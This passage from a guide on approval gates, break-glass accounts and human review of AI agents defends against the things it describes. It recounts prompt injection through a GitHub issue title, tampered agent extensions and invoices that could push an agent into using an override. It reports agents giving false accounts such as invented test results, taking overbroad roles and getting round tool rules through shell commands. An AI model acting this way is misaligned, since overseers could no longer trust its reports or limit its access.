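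Agents in a pipeline also give outsiders a way in. The Cline project, which makes a coding agent, used an AI model to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its GitHub page. In February 2026, the researcher who had examined Safe's pipeline showed that a malicious title on a report could make the model run commands, poison the build cache and reach the token used to publish releases. Days later, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline that installed a different agent on users' computers. The model only needed to read reports and suggest labels, so it could have worked without permission to run commands.

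Attackers also target the agents that developers install. In July 2025, an attacker used an overly broad GitHub token to add instructions to Amazon's Q Developer extension to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS released the altered version but said a syntax error stopped the code from running. In October 2026, someone put a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension on two marketplaces. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that the copy allowed remote logins to developers' machines and that one marketplace offered it for about 11 hours. Anthropic had not built that copy, so a provenance check against Anthropic's official repository would probably have rejected it. A similar check against Amazon's official repository might have passed the altered Q Developer extension, because the malicious instructions were in that repository.

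Code takes longer to review than most requests. If the agent opens 40 pull requests a day and two people each spend 20 minutes on every one, review takes about 27 hours of their combined time a day. AI reviewers can reject faulty changes before people see them, and the company can limit how many pull requests the agent may have open at once.

GitHub can require approval from a code owner, a person or team responsible for particular files. The workflow files, the list of dependencies and the code that alters stored data need closer review than other files, so the company should make its most experienced engineers their code owners. The list of code owners needs the same protection as the company's list of approvers.

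## Emergency overrides and how to limit them

A gate that needs three approvals also blocks the company when fewer than three approvers can respond. Three of the five approvers might be on the same flight, or the login service they all use might fail. Microsoft lists several ways for administrators to lose access to Entra, its service for managing logins, such as a phone network failure that blocks login codes. An approval rule can also cause a lockout. If a company requires approval to activate any administrator role but names no approvers, only administrators whose roles are already active can approve requests. When there are none, nobody can approve the first request.

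Companies prepare for lockouts with break-glass access, an emergency path that skips the normal approvals, named after breaking the glass to reach a fire alarm. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Break Glass Accounts with Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2022) gives the example of November 2018, when Microsoft's multi-factor login service failed. Administrators who had followed the advice to use multi-factor login risked being locked out.

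### The weakest path

Suppose the company lets its chief technology officer override the 3-of-5 gate alone. An attacker can now capture either three approvers or one officer. If G is the chance of capturing the gate and q the chance of capturing the override, the chance of capturing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − G)(1 − q).

With the earlier 2% chance per person, G is 0.0078% and q is 2%, so the total is 2.01%. The override makes a takeover about 260 times as likely. Raising the gate to 4-of-5 would only lower the total to about 2%.

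The table compares some alternatives, assuming that each person is reachable 90% of the time and, except in the last row, that the emergency holders are not among the five approvers.

| Who can release an action | Attacker can release one | Enough people reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| Three of five, or one officer | 2.01% | 99.9% |
| Three of five, or a password holder and a key holder together | 0.05% | 99.8% |
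| The same, with two holders for the password and two for the key | 0.16% | 99.98% |
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | Above 99.99% |

Splitting the emergency login between two people removes most of the added risk. AWS's *Break glass access* describes an arrangement where one trusted person has access to the password and another to the hardware key that completes the login.

The last column understates the need for an override because it assumes that approvers become unavailable independently of one another. If their shared login service fails, all five become unavailable at once, along with any override that uses the same service. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* lists this dependence as an anti-pattern.

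Attackers do choose the weaker path. Beanstalk's attacker used its emergency vote because the ordinary rule would have made the borrowed votes useless.

### Stopping an action and starting one

The company needs fewer overrides if one person can already stop things. Under the rules described earlier, anyone on the team can cancel a request, pause the agent or revoke a credential, and only the quorum can undo a pause or a revocation. Overrides are then needed only for the few actions that must start at once. Deleting a backup vault is never that urgent, but raising the limit on the number of servers can be. In AWS's example, a surge of customers forces someone to raise that limit while the login provider is down for four hours.

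| Request | One person can | Two emergency holders can | Three of five must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the production backup vault | Cancel the deletion | Do nothing more | Any deletion |
| Pay $2 million to a new supplier | Cancel the payment, or pause all the agent's payments | Pay listed suppliers up to $20,000 a month in total | Larger payments and new suppliers |
| Deploy a new release | Stop the rollout | Deploy a security fix that leaves stored data alone | A release that alters stored data |

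The power to stop a system must also still be available when an attack happens. In November 2025, attackers took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist* reported that some of the affected pools of money were so old that nobody could pause them any more. According to ForkLog, the worst losses were in version 5 pools, whose protective period had expired. A monitoring service automatically paused the version 6 pools, which escaped most of the damage.

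An expiry date on the pause power prevents whoever controls it from freezing customers' money forever. The guardian's power to cancel proposals needs one for a similar reason. But someone has to renew the power before it lapses. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) points out that whether a system can be paused determines what its operators can do in an incident. Trail of Bits had reported the rounding flaw in a related Balancer product in 2021 but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it, which is a good argument for a stop that doesn't depend on knowing the flaw.

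Some emergency stop mechanisms give their holders the power to do anything. After the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze about 30,766 ether that the attackers held there. Emergency actions on Arbitrum need approval from nine of the 12 members of its Security Council. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced a core contract with a version that had an extra function, froze the funds and restored the original contract, in one step. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, calls the decision "surprising and perhaps controversial" because the council moved the ether without the attackers' private keys. It could presumably move anyone else's ether in the same way. The council left the release of the funds to a later governance decision.

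An administrator account that can pause payments can probably make them too, so the company should build its emergency stop as a separate function that can only pause payments.

### What a halt can break

On 5 December 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers used the switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the rule's results and failed when it found none. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

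The company's own stops could do similar damage. Pausing the agent while it is converting the customer database to a new format may leave half the records in each format. Revoking the bank credential to stop a fraudulent payment also stops payroll. Going back to the previous release can leave the old software with records it can't read. The agent should therefore do long jobs in steps that it can finish or undo separately. The company should know what else uses a credential before it has to revoke it, and should first test every kind of stop on a small part of the system.

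A halt can also be late or incomplete. THORChain's automatic halt came after the money had gone, and Binance's stop on withdrawals left the attackers' delegation active. Attackers can also trigger halts on purpose, to disrupt the company or to rush it into using the override. The quorum should review each halt within a few hours rather than let it expire automatically, since an attacker could wait for it to expire.

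### Setting up emergency accounts

Microsoft, AWS and Google have published similar advice on emergency accounts. Adapted to the company, it comes to this:

1. Write down which failures count as an emergency and how to confirm them. AWS suggests checking the main and the standby login provider, and declaring an emergency only if both are down.
2. Create at least two accounts that don't depend on the login provider. Google Cloud recommends no more than five, because each has full control.
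3. Protect each account with hardware security keys. If administrators normally log in with a phone app, the emergency accounts should use something else. Google Cloud recommends registering at least two keys per account, in case one breaks.
4. Seal the password and the keys, and store them in different places with different holders. Microsoft recommends fireproof safes in separate locations.
5. Limit what the accounts can do and how long each session lasts.
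6. Send an alarm to people other than the holders at every login, including failed ones.
7. Review every use within a fixed time, such as two working days.
8. Replace the password after each use, reseal everything, and change the safe's combination whenever someone who knows it leaves.
9. Hold a drill at least every 90 days, and after changes in IT staff.

Microsoft prefers emergency accounts that aren't assigned to individuals, so that any authorised person can use them. AWS favours one account per emergency administrator, because its logs then show who logged in. If an organisation shares an account, it has to rely on the record of who opened the safe to identify the user. For a shared password, AWS recommends a company credential vault, which records who took the password out. Google Cloud advises against relying on password managers and prefers physical storage, which seems safer because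 the vault's software could be down in the same outage.

Step 5 limits how long the session lasts, not how long the credential is valid. Microsoft recommends a permanently active emergency role with credentials that never expire, because an expired credential is useless in an emergency. For most incidents, AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary credentials that people request through the ordinary login system and that expire automatically. A company then needs its sealed accounts only when that system is unavailable.

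Limiting what the accounts can do is harder, because the guidance gives them very broad powers. Microsoft assigns them the Global Administrator role, whose holder can take control of every Azure subscription in the same tenant. That person could then probably obtain the role that allows deletion of the company's backups, unless the Resource Guard is in a different tenant. AWS recommends an emergency role that can bypass service control policies, but the company should not extend this exemption to the policy that protects its backup vault. A retention lock in compliance mode still applies no matter who logs in.

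Microsoft once advised companies to exempt emergency accounts from multi-factor login, according to Practical 365, but no longer allows this. It still advises excluding them from other login rules that could block them, such as a requirement to use an approved device, so a login alarm matters more for these accounts than for ordinary ones. Microsoft's sample alarm goes off at a single login, but the customer chooses how often to run the check. Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, so an hourly check would be too slow.

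The reviewers first decide whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then compare what the person did with what the emergency required. AWS recommends linking each use to an open incident, so that a login without one stands out. It also lists a common mistake, which is using emergency access because changing a system directly is easier than going through the deployment pipeline. If that happens every week, the normal process is probably too slow, and the company should fix the process too.

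### When the override was missing

Cloudflare's network also failed for more than two hours on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security controls kept staff from the tools they needed in both this outage and the December one. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of those products can block the repair. Many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used a bot check that was down.

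Cloudflare had break-glass paths before its outages, but only a few people could use them, and they reached few tools. It has since built backup login paths for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. A drill like this would also have been worthwhile before the outages. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a payments technology firm that tested its emergency path across more than 50 accounts before a large migration and completed the migration without a lockout.

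On the earlier assumptions, each extra person who can act alone adds about two percentage points to the risk. In an emergency, many people need to see what is wrong, but few need to change anything. AWS has its security investigators use a read-only role, and the company could give most of its staff read-only emergency access too.

### Restoring backups after losing the main AWS organization

An attacker might take over the company's whole AWS organization, including its emergency accounts. The way back in is the approval team that the company keeps in a second AWS organization. AWS recommends preparing it in advance:

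1. Give the second organization its own login provider, preferably from a different vendor. This provider needs to hold only the approvers' accounts.
2. Share the team beforehand with every account that may request recovery. During an attack, the company can do this only if it can still reach the account that owns the team.
3. Keep the vault's identifier offline, because nobody can request access without it.

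Linking a vault to its first team needs no approval, but every later change needs the consent of the team already linked. An attacker who reached an unlinked vault first could link their own team, and the company would need that team's consent to remove it. The company should link its team as soon as it creates the vault, and add a service control policy that allows linking only to that team.

After an attack, someone in the second organization requests access, and the approvers should confirm the request by phone or another separate channel before they vote. If they approve it, staff can restore the database from the read-only view of the vault described earlier. AWS advises deciding beforehand what counts as the loss of an organization, so that approvers don't have to debate it during the attack.

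Read-only access still lets someone copy the whole customer database, so the team needs the same protection as one that approves large payments.

### Keeping the override away from agents

Some administrators have considered giving software an override. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* (2025) discusses assigning the Global Administrator role to a service principal, which is Entra's identity for a program. A poll of 817 votes produced no clear consensus. This approach avoids lockouts caused by a lost phone or forgotten password, but anyone who copies the program's credential gains full control without opening a safe or involving a second person. Google Cloud similarly advises against automatic password changes for emergency accounts because the script would need full administrator powers and would attract attackers.

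An agent is a worse choice than an ordinary script to trust with an emergency override, because it acts on text that outsiders write. A fraudulent invoice could lead the agent to use the override by claiming that a hospital will lose power unless the company pays within the hour. Even without an attacker, an agent that gets no answer from the approvers may treat the override as another way to finish its task.

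An agent without access to the emergency credential might still cause the emergency that justifies using it. AWS counts approvers as inactive after two missed sessions, so an agent that can open sessions might make the whole team inactive with two requests over a holiday weekend. An agent that can edit login settings could lock out all five approvers by mistake. KelpDAO's attacker created a similar emergency for software by flooding the software's uncompromised data sources.

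Evidence of an emergency should come from sources that the agent can't influence, such as a phone call to the login provider. The company can also limit the number of requests the agent has open and hold those requests until working hours. An agent can safely be allowed to cancel its own requests or pause itself, but not to halt everyone's payments, because a halt could create pressure for an override.

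When someone opens the sealed credentials, the gate should pause the agent and cancel its pending requests. The emergency holders should then act only on instructions that a person has written, and the agent should stay paused until the reviewers know what caused the emergency.

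## Testing approvers, and what they cannot see in a request

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many people approve harmful requests they have read, often within seconds. The company's rules, including those for emergencies, rely on people refusing such requests.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

Makers of coding agents have the most data because their products constantly ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most prompts are for routine commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a description of a whole task than at a single command.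 The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

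The result suited Anthropic, which published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and an approver who answers for the company's money will probably do better. The classifier is not a full substitute for human approval. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real work, mostly because it misclassified something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

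Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. Part of this group joined later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The result is still a reason for the company not to treat "ask a person" as a safe default for actions its rules don't settle.

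Better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
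| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from rearranging them is uncertain, because with only 20 people per display the data are also consistent with no effect. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

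An earlier experiment, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), had 22 people do eight web tasks alone and watch an agent do eight more on video. Letting the video play counted as approval, whereas AWS treats silence as rejection. In Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and tired them.

### Approving more and commenting less

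Changes in how people review over months may matter more to the company than fatigue within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

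As approval rates for agents' code rose, the changes an agent submitted did not get smaller, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval rates for code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. Habit explains this pattern better than a general softening of standards does. But the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved, or reviewers may have had good reason to trust them more. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described this habit in their own work, saying they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

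Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. The company can use its approval log to do both.

### Adding up several approvers

None of these experiments put several approvers on one request, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Research on how people oversee AI in real work is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). For now, the company has to use what one person catches to estimate what a group would catch.

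Suppose two reviewers must both approve, and each catches 60% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of harmful requests. If they rely on the agent's summary, the same misleading summary can deceive them both, and they can miss up to 40%, as many as one reviewer alone.

Yan's results show that people's mistakes can be far from independent. If each person approved 40.3% of the overreach at random, three people would all approve 0.403³, or about 7%, of it. But people agreed about which actions looked fine. A call to the airport was approved by 30 of the 34 participants, and a public post about the trip by only seven. Calculating the chance of three approvals for each action and then averaging gives about 13%, twice the first estimate. A call to an airport does little harm, but a fraudster would look for requests that, like this one, most people find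 reasonable.

The company's 3-of-5 rule adds a further problem. The table assumes independent mistakes and compares two ways of counting:

| Each approver misses | All of three approvers must agree | Any three of five, with all five answering |
|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (Hossain's best display) | 1.4% get through | 9.5% get through |
| 40% | 6.4% | 31.7% |
| 55% (Hossain's short description) | 16.6% | 59.3% |
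| 86.4% (Anthropic's testers) | 64.5% | 98.0% |

The last column is much worse because the gate counts approvals and ignores refusals, so a harmful request passes if any three of the five people approve it. Requiring three approvals out of five makes a quorum harder to capture, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but the two extra approvers are also two more people who might approve a bad request.

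The fix is to let one refusal hold the request until someone has settled the objection. A request then goes straight through only if the first three people to answer all approve it, and the middle column shows this case. The rule also delays legitimate requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 14.2% of them, as the users of Hossain's best display did, all three will approve only 0.858³, or 63%, and more than a third would wait for a second look. That is acceptable for ten requests a day but probably not for a hundred.

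### A drill with planted requests

The company can measure its own approvers by sending them harmful requests on purpose, much as Anthropic's vendor did:

1. Someone who isn't an approver writes the requests, based on real attacks: a supplier's invoice with a changed account number, a vault that holds the only working copy, a release with an unexpected new component.
2. Before sending one, this person puts its action hash on a list that the enforcement point always refuses, so that three valid signatures achieve nothing. The changed account should also belong to the company, in case the block fails.
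3. The request arrives through the ordinary gate, at an unannounced time and among real requests. Approvers know that drills happen but not when.
4. The same day, the organiser tells everyone who answered it what they could have noticed and where.

Planted requests alone would reward people who refuse everything, so the company should record how the approvers treat legitimate requests too:

| Figure | What it can reveal |
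|---|---|
| Share of planted requests each approver missed, by type | Who needs better information, and about what |
| Share that collected three approvals | The real protection that the gate gives |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | Approvers who avoid blame by refusing |
| Seconds between opening and answering | Approval without reading |
| Misses by number of requests already answered that day | Fatigue, and a sensible daily limit |
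| Which evidence the approver opened | Whether they all relied on one source |

The most useful comparison is between the first two figures. Suppose five approvers each review the same 40 planted requests, and each wrongly approves 30% of them. If their mistakes were independent, about 16% of the requests, six or seven, would get at least three approvals. If 12 requests get that many, the approvers probably share a source of information or a habit, and adding a sixth person like them would not help.

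It takes many planted requests to show that an approver's miss rate is low. An approver who catches 30 in a row could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, because someone who misses 9.5% of them would catch all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A drill also tests only the tricks its designer has thought of. People who expect drills may be more careful for a while, which is a benefit.

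### What the checking costs, and what it is for

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer service agent at a bank, and model usage only 20 to 25%. These figures are McKinsey's own analysis and cover one kind of work. For onboarding new customers, it expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of runs. If one person does each customer service review and the bank wanted three, the variable cost would rise to about two and a half times its current level, and oversight would make up almost 90% of it.

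People disagree about what this money buys. One view is that approval mainly assigns responsibility. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks should collect evidence on where a checkpoint catches problems, but that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if approvers rarely step in. A company that has lost $2 million does need to know who agreed to the payment.

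The objection is that a signature can assign blame without giving anyone control. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recalls Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a stricter test by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, under which responsibility for a system's behaviour can be traced to a person only if they understood it and could influence it.

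There is also some evidence that approval prevents harm. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action stopped about 60% of those that went beyond the task, and Hossain's best display more than halved harmful approvals compared with a short description. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills an overseer needs, and that developers leave most oversight to users without giving them the means to do it.

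In practice, the two views lead to the same recommendations. An approver who has eight seconds and only the agent's summary is unlikely to stop a fraud and doesn't deserve the blame for missing one. The company should keep the signatures as a record whatever the drills show, but rely on them to prevent harm only as far as the measured miss rate justifies.

### What an attentive quorum cannot see

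Some harm won't appear in the request even if the drills go well, the approvers are rested and honest, and nobody has altered their screens as attackers did at Bybit.

**Effects that depend on the system's state.** The agent asks to delete every storage volume that isn't attached to a server. When the approvers check, the only unattached volumes are twelve abandoned test volumes. The command runs that night, while engineers have briefly detached the live customer database's volume for maintenance, and deletes that volume too. The command hasn't changed, so the action hash still matches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, describes a small version of this. An agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line reads as the user's home directory, and deleted the whole directory.

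**Scripts that fetch more instructions.** Suppose the approvers read a ten-line installation script, and one line downloads a file from a supplier's website and runs it. Their signatures cover only the ten lines, so whoever controls the website can change the file after they sign. A signed build has the same gap if the finished program downloads code after it starts. A script can also run code already on the machine that the approvers don't see. Zhong's example is a prompt to run a Python setup file, which looks routine, but approving it allows anything the file contains.

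Steps that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. In Hossain's example, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but sending the report would break the user's restriction. The log of earlier steps would reveal the problem, but people find it hard to use. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the plain log and the same number with the better display.

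**Open-ended grants.** An employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier stopped it. If three approvers had seen only "billing access" and approved the request, they would have authorised everything the role allows, for as long as the grant lasted. Developers often make similarly broad grants themselves. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python command without asking in effect lets it run anything.

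**The agent's reasons.** When the agent says the backup vault is redundant, it may have worked this out correctly or read it in a document that an attacker planted, and the request looks the same either way. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. In 11% of the incidents where Zhong's team could tell how the agent reacted, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

For that reason, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, and found that the classifier did worse when it could read them. Hiding the user's messages too made the classifier block things the user had plainly asked for. The company's approvers should likewise see the employee's original instruction and the recorded facts before the agent's reason, which the display should label as a claim.

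### Why no program can check every other program

It would help if software could read a script and report whether it will ever do harm. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to practically every question about what programs do. The argument, applied to the vault, goes like this:

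1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given any script and its input, it always answers correctly whether the script will delete the vault.
2. A second person writes a script that takes another script's text as its input. It asks the checker whether that script would delete the vault if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, the new script stops. If the answer is no, it deletes the vault.
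3. This person now runs the new script on its own text. If the checker answers yes, the script stops and the vault survives. If the checker answers no, the script deletes the vault.

The checker is wrong both times, so a perfect one can't exist.

The proof rules out a checker that answers correctly for every script, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. Hossain's monitor, for example, classes an action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and the gate in the researchers' test blocked violations and unknowns. The monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. With one agent, it cut the share of harmful actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. A company can also permit only requests simple enough to check completely, such as a payment with four fields.

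Missing information is a more common obstacle than Turing's result. A checker that reads the ten-line installation script can't read a file the supplier hasn't written yet, and it can't determine from the script whether the company still needs the data the script deletes.

### Partial remedies

**Narrow commands** remove most of what approvers have to predict. If the agent can only call a function that deletes one named volume, rather than submit a script, the request lists twelve names and the live database isn't among them. This works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents could use general shell commands to do what the rules on their built-in tools forbade. Narrow commands also don't stop harmless steps from adding up to something harmful. Each step in Hossain's invoice example was narrow.

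**A dry run** asks a tool to list the changes it would make without making them. For the storage volumes, the approvers could sign this list instead of the command. The enforcement point could then repeat the dry run just before execution and refuse if the list had changed. But the list may be wrong if the tool is unreliable, and a malicious script can print a false one.

**Simulation**, which would have exposed the Bybit transaction, also works for scripts. It records what a script does instead of relying on the script's own output. But a script might behave differently during the test, for example by checking the server's name or waiting until a later date. Simulations also usually replace outside services, such as the bank and the email service, with stand-ins.

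Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent's commands run normally but holds their changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see what each command had changed noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and they stayed on hold for the user to reject. YoloFS covers only files, and it can't take back a secret once the agent has read it, so it asks the user before allowing sensitive reads. The user must also still review a list of changes, and may be as tired as any other approver.

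**Staged release** limits how many people a bad change can reach. The company could install its new version for 1% of its customers, wait a day, and continue only if nothing has gone wrong. Cloudflare's December change reached its whole network within seconds, without such a pause. A larger stage catches rarer faults. With a million customers, a 1% stage covers 10,000. A fault that affects one customer in 5,000 would have about an 86% chance of appearing at least once in that stage, but a fault that affects one in 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance. A flaw that appears at the end of the financial year, or a backdoor that waits for a signal, would pass every stage. Staged release does little for payments beyond allowing a small test transfer, and it does not prevent data from leaking during the first stage.

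**Checks after execution** compare what happened with what the approvers signed: which volumes remain, what the bank statement lists, how many errors the new release causes. They should use records that the agent can't write to. In 68% of the incidents where Zhong's team knew how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as though nothing was wrong. Users usually noticed the harm at once, but in about one case in ten they found out later. The value of a late check depends on whether anything can still be undone, and about 40% of the incidents with a known outcome caused permanent loss.

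**An undo window** keeps the old state for a while after the action. The gate could disconnect a volume and keep its data for 14 days before erasing it, at the cost of two weeks' storage. The agent must not be able to shorten the window, and someone has to notice the mistake before it closes, which is difficult because agents work fast. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recorded 54 cases in which the user of a more autonomous agent could intervene only late or not at all. Completed payments and published secrets have no reliable undo window. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that the prompt should show whether an action can be reversed, so that the company's approvers know where to spend their five minutes.
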